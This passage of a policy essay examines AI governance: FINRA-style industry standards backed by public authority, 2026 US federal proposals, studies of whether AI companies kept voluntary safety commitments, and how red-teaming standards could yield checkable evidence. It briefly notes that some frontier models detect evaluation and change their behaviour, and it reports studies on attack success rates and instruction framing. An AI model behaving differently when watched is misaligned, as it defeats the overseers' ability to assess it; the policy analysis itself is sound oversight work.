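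Public authority does not guarantee accountability either. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's accountability for medical devices that use AI as strong, because the agency reviews evidence before devices are sold, publishes summaries of its decisions and can withdraw its authorisation. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 such devices, mostly narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess. Rost rates accountability lower for American courts that use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Wisconsin's Supreme Court could not verify the program's method, which its developer protects as a trade secret, and no body systematically investigates its errors. These ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the contrast suggests that a regulator needs specific powers to see evidence and act on it. Even a regulator with full access to a frontier model and its training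 logs could misjudge it, because some of these models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour.

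## The case for industry standards backed by public authority

The middle position in the debate divides the work between private experts and the state. Private experts write the technical rules and keep them up to date, since a regulator without enough specialists may misjudge a frontier model. The state makes membership compulsory, since an industry body without legal powers can't stop a developer from leaving. It also approves the rules and can step in when the private body fails.

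In the earlier example of two laboratories, a law that allowed only members to sell frontier models would stop a laboratory from escaping a fine by leaving the body. Public approval of the rules also partly answers the objection that companies have no right to decide how much risk other people should bear. Supporters can cite FINRA, the brokers' regulator that most American proposals of 2026 copy, as a working example.

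### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit corporation with more than 3,000 member firms. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one available to most of them. A firm that dislikes FINRA's rules therefore cannot switch to a more lenient association.

FINRA writes its own rules, but most changes have to pass through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC):

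1. FINRA's board votes on a proposal. At its June 2026 meeting, FINRA (2026) reported, the board approved several for filing, including one on remote inspections.
2. FINRA files the proposal, and the SEC publishes it for comment. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) concerns amendments to two rules on raising capital, which FINRA had filed five days earlier.
3. The SEC approves or rejects the proposal. By law it has at most 240 days from publication.

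Some FINRA changes take effect as soon as the SEC receives the filing, as a fee change did in April 2026, according to an SEC notice (2026). The SEC can suspend such a change within the next 60 days. It can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

According to FINRA's April *Election Notice* (2026), the board has 22 to 25 members. The chief executive has one seat, the industry has ten and members of the public have the remaining 11 to 14. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. Each firm votes only for candidates in its own size category, according to FINRA's June *Election Notice* (2026), so the largest brokerages cannot choose all seven.

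FINRA's members fund it through fees. According to FINRA (2026), it also collects fines, and its board decides separately how to spend them, as it did in March for the previous year's fines.

FINRA can censure, fine, suspend or expel a firm, and bar an individual from the industry. A firm that loses its case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that the Constitution forbids a private body to expel a company from its industry without government review. An AI body with the power to keep a developer off the market would probably face the same limit.

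The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI resembles FINRA mainly in name and purpose.

| Feature | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory under federal law | Voluntary, with terms undecided |
| Approval of rules | The SEC | Nobody outside the body |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Not announced |
| Funding | Members' fees, plus fines | Not announced |
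| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion, bans on individuals | Not announced |
| Appeal | To the SEC, then the courts | Not announced |

The founders could copy FINRA's board and funding without anyone's permission, but they can't make membership compulsory or give themselves a public overseer. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to join the first round of evaluations. The working group had not settled whether the Authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, though some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.

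Even with compulsory membership, an AI body would differ from FINRA in some ways. FINRA has thousands of members and does not depend on any one firm's fees, whereas an AI body might have half a dozen members and depend heavily on each one's fees. Another difference, raised in the Council on Foreign Relations article, is that a body with early access to every laboratory's unreleased models would be among the world's most attractive targets for spies. Its findings could also be national security secrets, a problem FINRA's inspectors have never had, so it would have to decide how much of its evidence the public could see.

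### The federal plan of July 2026

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government seemed ready to provide the public authority that industry standards lacked. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, describes a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it.

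The plan was meant to please both Wall Street firms, which wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and AI companies, which wanted an end to improvised interventions such as the June freeze of Anthropic's models. It would have given both industries a larger part in setting safety standards. Hassabis's similar proposal won praise from Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, even though Altman and Musk rarely agree. But the officials had not specified what tests the watchdog would require, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

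By August the administration was circulating a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) also reported on 28 August that progress had stopped. 李 attributes the halt to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

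Bessent's public position in September differed considerably from the July plan. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) describes an interview on 21 September in which he refused to let the government become a "liability shield" for the laboratories and said they could slow down whenever they wanted. His worry about liability is reasonable, since a company whose model has passed an official test may well cite the result when somebody sues. But public supervision doesn't have to remove liability. A brokerage that belongs to FINRA may still have to compensate a customer it has cheated, and a statute creating an AI body could state that passing its tests is no defence.

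Even if Trump had signed the order, it might not have created a true equivalent of FINRA. FINRA's authority over its members comes from an act of Congress. An executive order mainly directs federal agencies, and the SEC's powers concern securities, not the release of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately held in July. So compulsory membership would probably have required new legislation.

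The White House puts industry agreement first and leaves public authority for some later date. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating voluntary rules as permanent could produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

### Trust but verify

Public authority can also support private expertise without an industry body. In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues describe a "trust but verify" approach, which first appeared in a California policy report. Companies design and carry out their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies have the power to check the companies' claims about the risks and how well their safeguards work. California's SB 53 follows this approach, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

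The argument starts from what the Carnegie report calls an evidence dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A duty to disclose, with checks, is useful in both cases. It makes companies produce the evidence legislators need for stricter rules later, and it doesn't require anyone to know today which red-teaming method is best.

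This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but a lot depends on what the public body verifies. An inspector with the logs could confirm the hypothetical bank's account of its two-week test. If the bank had instead promised one tester for one afternoon and kept its promise, an inspector who checked only for honesty would have to pass the bank, even though the test would almost certainly have missed the leak.

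The Carnegie version avoids part of this problem because it also covers effectiveness. But to judge effectiveness, the inspector needs some idea of what an adequate test looks like, and every company has written its own definition. A common standard, written by an industry body and approved by the state, could supply a shared one. The inspector could then check whether the bank had kept its promise and whether the promise met the standard.

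The Carnegie report treats SB 53 as a first step. It says California still has to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and how to sort the incident reports it receives. It also recommends that the state strengthen outside evaluation, without which officials would have few ways to verify companies' claims.

### Too slow and too political

Supporters of pure self-regulation object that a public overseer would bring back the delays that private rules are supposed to avoid. If Hassabis's quarterly updates each needed approval and the overseer took the full 240 days the SEC is allowed, two more updates would be due before the first took effect.

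One reply is to adapt FINRA's faster route for fees. New benchmark questions could take effect on filing, while any change to the score that blocks a release would need approval first. But new questions can also change which models pass. Say the pass mark is 95 per cent, and the rival chatbot from the earlier example fails because it refuses only 180 of the 200 requests. If the body replaces ten of the requests the chatbot failed to refuse with ten that the chatbot can already refuse, the score rises to 190 out of 200, or 95 per cent, and the chatbot passes without having improved. The overseer would therefore need the power to suspend a quick change, as the SEC has, and staff who could spot a change like this in time.

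The political half of the objection is harder to answer. After the June freeze, Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the libertarian R Street Institute, said that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). He worried that the government could use oversight against companies it disliked. The administration has done little to calm such fears. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework for testing models before release, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

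Supporters of the middle position can reply that these are examples of government acting without a structure like FINRA's. A statute could require the overseeing agency to publish proposed rules, take comments and give reasons, and could let companies appeal to a court. A president who wanted to punish one developer would then have to overcome a written standard that applied to every developer. This would make abuse slower and more visible but would not prevent it, because the president would still appoint the agency's leaders.

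### Too close to the industry

Supporters of binding law worry instead that companies will have too much influence over the body that regulates them, and they can point to FINRA's history. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had failed to enforce some of its rules and to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly. Nasdaq's market makers, the firms that quote prices at which they will buy and sell shares, had undue influence over the NASD, which was supposed to police them. The SEC imposed 14 undertakings on the NASD, including independent public representation in its governance.

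Thirty years later, FINRA wants to undo part of that settlement. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board with one or two more industry governors than public ones, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Public governors would hold between 41.7 and 47.4 per cent of the seats, excluding the chief executive's. FINRA argues that the old conflict disappeared when the NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006, that professional staff decide on enforcement, and that the board would benefit from more industry expertise. The audit committee would keep its public majority. As of late November, the SEC had not ruled.

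Supporters of the middle position reply that in 1996 the SEC, an outside authority, found the problem and had the power to impose a remedy. If the same thing happened at a purely voluntary AI body, the public could only hope that the members corrected themselves. This is a fair argument for public backing, but the SEC acted only after the harm was done, and the current request shows that a safeguard can come under pressure long after people have forgotten the scandal that led to it.

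The EU's AI Act faces a similar risk because it relies partly on technical standards and a voluntary code of practice to spell out its legal duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that industry involvement in setting those standards could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. They also doubt that governments currently have the expertise and money to oversee such systems well, which would make it hard to remove companies from the process.

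Even the people who design public oversight come from a small pool. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI.

One remedy is to have the government do more of the work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI models, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, and that independent examiners work inside AI companies. The industry would have far less influence over what counts as dangerous.

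The Council on Foreign Relations article would keep a larger role for the industry. Companies could pay for shared testing infrastructure, but only neutral, non-industry sources would fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". FINRA would not meet this condition, because its members' fees pay for writing the rules as well as enforcing them.

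## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

The case for self-regulation depends partly on whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce. The 2023 White House commitments provide the longest record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories.

### How the 16 companies scored

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company red-teams its models internally. With 16 companies, this made 480 judgments. Two researchers scored each one separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

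The average score was 53 per cent, and scores ranged from 13.3 per cent for Apple to 83.3 per cent, or 25 of 30 points, for OpenAI. Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had much less time than the others to publish anything.

The companies did worse on red teaming, averaging 35 per cent. The scores for individual indicators show where evidence was lacking.

| What the company promised | Companies with published evidence, out of 16 |
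|---|---|
| Red teaming by its own staff | 7 |
| Red teaming by outsiders | 8 |
| Red teaming of every risk area on the White House list | 2 |
| A report on its safety evaluations | 5 |
| A report on its adversarial testing | 5 |
| A report on its models' capabilities | 16 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk area. Amazon described several rounds of red teaming on safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness, but the researchers found no evidence that it had tested whether its models could copy themselves or what they could do with tools. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models.

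The highest average, 92.2 per cent, was for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Companies without audio or image models received the points automatically, which raised the average. The eight companies with such models averaged 83.9 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies had the lowest average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The paper gives this average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, because its text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points but its score tables give Palantir all three points. Weight security ranks last with either figure, and the overall average rounds to 53 per cent in both cases.

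Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored an average of 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership may not explain this gap, because the members at the time included the largest developers, which had the most staff to test models and write reports. Four of them founded the Forum in the same month that they signed the commitments, and nobody had scored them beforehand, so they may already have been more careful. Supporters of an industry standards body could still cite the gap, especially since the Forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments.

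The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that joined in September 2023, with 69.0 per cent against 44.6 per cent. This is nearly the same finding, because the first seven were the six Forum members and Inflection, which scored 36.7 per cent. The figures therefore can't show whether signing early, joining the Forum or being a large developer made the difference.

### What a zero can and cannot show

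A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could test its models thoroughly, say nothing about it and score zero for red teaming. Adobe disclosed that it red-teamed Firefly, its image generator, but got no point for internal red teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Companies may also have good reason not to disclose how they protect their weights, since a detailed description could help an intruder. They have little reason to keep bounties secret, since bounties can attract reports only if outsiders know about them, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment.

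A point can be just as hard to interpret. All 16 companies earned one for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a consortium run by NIST, but the researchers could not tell whether members shared anything about risks there. Meta earned a point for child protection because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

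The companies' own accounts were more favourable. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) reports that six of the seven original signatories described in detail what they had done, while Inflection sent a general statement. All seven said they used both internal and external testing. Wang and colleagues found published evidence of internal red teaming at six of the seven, but of external red teaming at only four. Amazon and Microsoft may well have used outside testers, but the documents the study accepted do not confirm it.

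Some former employees disputed the industry's account. Miller reported that William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a US Senate committee in September 2024 that AI companies were putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. Saunders had resigned after losing faith in OpenAI's decisions, so he was not a neutral witness, but he had seen the company's work firsthand. The companies' updates might have settled some of this dispute if they had included independent checks, but none of the updates used the word "audit".

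Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making voluntary commitments, explaining what they did to meet each one and whether they changed anything as a result. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its promises alongside its actions. Such a page makes the promises easier to check, though the company chooses what to put on it.

### Late and missing safety reports

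The promise to publish a report with each significant release should be one of the easiest to check. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, said in September 2024 that companies had "lived up to" it by publishing model cards, documents that describe a model's tests and performance. In the White House study, model cards and similar documents were common, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for reporting both their safety evaluations and their adversarial testing.

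Two releases in 2025 showed that the promise leaves companies to decide when to publish safety information and for which models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

Both explanations depend on the scope of the promise. The White House text does not specify whether an experimental version that the public can use counts as a significant release. OpenAI owed a report on GPT-4.1, which was stronger than GPT-4, if the July 2023 wording refers to the frontier at that time, but probably not if the frontier moves with each release.

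Google's delay matters even if the company finished its tests before the launch. A report published three weeks late may still help customers, but outsiders can no longer use it to question the decision to release the model.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 made a more definite promise to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds. The thresholds were due by the next summit, planned for France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

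The number of signatories later grew from 16 to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that 12 of the 20 had published a framework and six had not. The other two had published narrower documents. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories.

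More than half of the frameworks counted in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* dated from 2025. The deadline was the French summit in February of that year, so these companies had either waited until the last few weeks or missed it.

In July 2026, more than two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that one signatory, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no published framework, and it urged another, Mistral, to publish a full one. Z.ai clearly did not keep its promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no published frameworks either, but neither had signed the Seoul commitments.

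A company can formally keep its promise to publish a safety framework even if the framework commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

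Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and comparing AI companies with nuclear operators does set a high bar. Their comparison of the companies with one another is harder to dismiss. A company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. At least one company had already committed to each of those practices, so competitors can't easily call them impossible.

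Two of the weakest areas concern testing directly. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, and finding such risks is the main reason to use open-ended red teaming. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

These scores measure what the companies wrote down. A company may test its models well despite having a thin framework, or ignore a detailed one.

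### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. They called this moving the goalposts, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

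The usual explanation is competition. Some companies now make a pause depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

The argument has some force. As in the earlier example of the two laboratories, if one careful laboratory stops and the others continue, the public may face almost the same danger, and the careful laboratory loses its influence over how the technology develops. But the promise was most valuable in this situation, because a company hardly needs a pledge to pause when it has nothing to lose by pausing.

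Standards can also fall across a whole industry without any company breaking its promises, if those promises depend on what competitors do. For example, three companies might each promise not to release a model more than 5 points riskier, on some agreed scale, than the riskiest already on the market. If the riskiest model starts at zero, the first company can release a model at 5, the second at 10 and the third at 15, and all three will have kept their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could lower standards collectively.

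A company may have good reason to revise a commitment, such as finding that a threshold was badly set or that a test no longer measures what it should. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. They point out that outsiders need a log of changes, with reasons, to distinguish such weakening from honest correction.

Companies have strengthened their frameworks too. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Anthropic committed to third-party audits, and Meta published more detail on how it identifies risks. The Future of Life Institute reports that these companies, along with OpenAI and xAI, published and updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Binding law may therefore account for some of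 the improvement.

### What the yearly scores add

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. On a scale from 0 to 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). All three had scored slightly lower in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), at 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. The same three companies had weakened their pledges to pause, so a company's overall grade can rise even when it weakens one of its most important promises.

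Small changes in these grades probably mean little, because each reviewer decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The grades also compare companies with the reviewers' idea of good practice, not with what the companies promised. Several reviewers share the institute's concerns about AI risk. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, and none had answered the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their model weights, because their customers can decide which safety controls to build in.

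The institute hopes that public grades will put pressure on companies through their reputations. Five of the nine companies completed the latest survey, though the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says there was almost no interest at first. This suggests that some companies care about the grades, but it is weaker evidence that the grades lead them to change their testing.

Disclosure, by contrast, has declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. The average score fell 17 points in a year to 41, though the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), puts it at 40. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

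The fall in the average exaggerates the change. The researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. These four scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 50, so they may account for roughly half the fall. But of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse and only IBM and Writer improved.

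Companies also became less willing to help the researchers. In 2024, 74 per cent of those contacted agreed to prepare a transparency report, but in 2025 only 30 per cent did. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that prepared a report in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, not on industry-wide incentives.

Most of this decline does not reflect broken promises, because the index covers many things, such as training data, that the White House and Seoul commitments never required companies to disclose. A high score also does not prove that a company kept its promises. IBM led the 2025 index with 95 points, but it had earned no points for red teaming in the White House study, and METR's list shows that IBM had not published a framework for severe risks after Seoul.

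### Vague promises and precise ones

Vague promises are hard to break and equally hard to verify. The White House text commits companies to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" without saying how much would be enough. Wang and colleagues cite such ambiguity as a main reason their two scorers at first disagreed on almost a quarter of judgments. Customers and legislators have little chance of telling whether a company has kept its word if careful researchers reading the same documents can't agree.

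Safety frameworks have the same problem where it matters most. According to Stelling and colleagues, most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. If the bank promised to consider delaying its chatbot, as appropriate, if testers found a leak, it could briefly discuss a delay, launch the chatbot the same day and still have kept its promise.

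Outsiders could more easily check promises that were precise. The White House listed the risks that red teaming should cover, so the researchers could identify 14 companies that had not shown that their red teaming covered every risk. The Seoul signatories had to publish a particular kind of document, so METR could list those that had not.

The records do not show a simple pattern of companies keeping precise promises and breaking vague ones. Few companies showed that they followed the clause on restricting access to model weights, though it is fairly specific. Some vague commitments also scored badly, including the one to help citizens understand AI, for which no company earned a point.

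Companies also seem more likely to keep a promise when doing so does little harm to their business. Watermarking had the best results, even counting only the companies it applied to, and many of them followed shared technical standards from an industry coalition. Six of the eight companies that made audio or image models sat on the coalition's steering committee. This is probably the best evidence that companies can write a usable standard and then follow it. But marking an image does not usually delay a product, while pausing a model can make a company lose its lead, and four of the largest developers have weakened their promises to pause. The pattern is plausible but rests on few cases. It is still a reason not to assume that rules that could stop a release would work as well as watermarking did.

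Companies could make their existing promises easier to check without waiting for a new law. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how a company, or a firm it hires, can turn each commitment into controls, which are specific procedures a reviewer can look for. Checking controls leaves much less room for interpretation than grading the original wording. Such reviews are already common in finance and technology, and AI companies use them for other purposes.

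The bank might turn a promise to "test thoroughly before launch" into three controls. At least five outside testers would spend ten working days on the chatbot, the bank would keep their complete logs for two years, and a named manager would sign a statement that no known leak remained. A reviewer could check each of these in an afternoon, but would still need to ask whether ten days was enough and whether the bank had cut the figure from twenty the week before without announcing it. A fourth control would therefore need to require the bank to publish any change, with its reasons, before relying on it.

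## Whether a red-teaming standard can produce evidence that outsiders can check

A reviewer could confirm that the hypothetical bank's testers spent ten working days on its chatbot and still not know whether they tested it well. If the testers report a leak, an outsider with the same version of the chatbot can usually reproduce it by repeating their steps. If they report nothing, the outsider has nothing to reproduce and can only judge how hard and how sensibly they looked. A red-teaming standard therefore matters most for tests that find little, which are the results a company most wants to publicise.

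In their 2024 survey, Feffer and Sinha compared six red-teaming exercises: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. The exercises differed in their goals, the kinds of people recruited, the resources testers were given and how much the organisers published. Feffer and Sinha relied on public reports, which may not cover everything the companies did. The survey includes a list of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise, such as how much computing power the testers have and who will see their report. These questions are a good basis for a standard, but they don't set minimum requirements.

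### Scope, team, access and time

Scope comes first, because testers are unlikely to find a harm that nobody asked them to look for. The company has to name the exact version of the system, the harms it is testing for and the result that would count as a failure. Most of the six exercises had a broad scope, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and the developers hoped this would produce a wide variety of attacks. But testers with little time sometimes kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, according to Feffer and Sinha, and they may have left the more difficult areas completely untested. The bank could avoid this by reserving three days for attempts to reveal a balance, three for attempts to move money and four for anything else the testers think of.

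Feffer and Sinha found three kinds of red team, each of which finds different things: hand-picked specialists, crowds of paid workers or volunteers, and AI models that attack other models. The widow who broke the bank's chatbot wrote in Portuguese, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that most testing still takes place only in English, so a typical team might have missed that leak. A standard can keep the testers' names private but require the company to publish how many there were, how many came from outside, who paid them, and which languages and specialist subjects they knew.

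Outside testers have the most reason to complain about access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. A company could say that an ordinary customer account is appropriate, but a tester using one can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is blocking its dangerous answers.

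AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published that September with more than 100 signatories, proposes a more precise rule. It asks companies to give embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company, the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. This includes data, tools, physical spaces and private conversations with employees, except for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. The rule is easier to check than "appropriate" because a reviewer can compare the outsider's permissions with an employee's. It also puts more people in contact with unreleased models, so the company would have to vet the evaluators as carefully as its own staff.

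The standard also has to specify when testing happens. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the incident's timing supports it. A model already running inside the company can do damage before its developer prepares to sell it. Late testing is a smaller problem for the bank, which can keep the chatbot away from real accounts until the testers have finished.

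*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. A company could describe an exercise of either length as red teaming in a safety report. When AI models do the attacking, readers learn very little from the hours spent and need to know the number of attempts and the computing power used. A standard might set both based on the time and money a real attacker could spend. A thief who wants one customer's balance may spend a few evenings on it, while a criminal group after every customer's balance would spend much more.

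### The written instructions

The instructions that testers receive can change the result of a red-teaming exercise nearly as much as the choice of model does. Feffer and colleagues tested this with instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AISI. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) and at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model then produced 100 attacks from each version and aimed them at five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. A different AI model scored each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. After technical failures, 20,812 results remained.

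| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm described in moderate detail | 16.1% |
| Harm described precisely | 17.3% |
| Short instructions | 18.0% |
| Medium-length instructions | 14.9% |
| Long instructions | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

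The largest gap, between instructions with and without examples, is also one of the less certain. The researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and how much detail they used to describe it. Whether instructions included examples or definitions depended on which of only five originals they came from, so some other difference between the originals may explain part of the gap. A single AI model judged every response, and the attackers were also AI models, which might react to instructions differently from people. But the main patterns reappeared when a proprietary frontier model was the attacker, and again when it was the target.

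In the statistical model, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. Those factors would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 20 and 21 per cent, respectively. So a reader who sees that one chatbot resisted more attacks than another can't tell whether it is safer or whether its testers had a different brief.

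A company could sometimes get a low attack success rate by changing the exercise's instructions, without changing the model. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models tested, succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3 per cent of the time when they named one specific and very serious harm. The researchers think that naming the harm triggered the model's safeguards. An exercise that covered only the most feared weapon could therefore make such a model look much safer than a broader exercise would.

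In the study, attacks succeeded less often when the testers' instructions defined the harm. This is a problem for anyone drafting a standard, who would naturally require the company to define each harm so that everyone counts the same things. The difference was only just statistically significant, so it is no reason to do without definitions. The company could put them in the guide for the people who score the results and give the testers looser instructions, though the study did not try this arrangement.

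Feffer and colleagues want companies to disclose the instructions along with the results. If the exact wording could help someone misuse a model, the company can instead describe the instructions' main features, such as their length, the harms they named and whether they gave examples. That would let outsiders judge whether two exercises were comparable without giving anyone a set of prompts.

### Scoring the failures and counting the attempts

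Somebody has to decide how serious each successful attack is. A success rate counts every failure equally, so twenty harmless slips look worse than one leak of every customer's balance. The bank could agree on a scale before the test: level 1 if the chatbot confirms that somebody has an account, level 2 if it reveals the balance, and level 3 if it moves money. Two people could then score each failure separately and publish how often they agreed, as the researchers who scored the White House commitments did. AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators say where their conclusions differ from those of employees. This would be especially useful for severity, because a company can downgrade a failure from level 3 to level 2 without hiding it. A stopping rule could then use the scale, for example by barring a launch until every failure at level 2 or above is repaired.

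Counting is hardest when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that the bank's testers make 300 attempts and every one fails. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and no attempt affects another, the chance of seeing no successes at all is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099.

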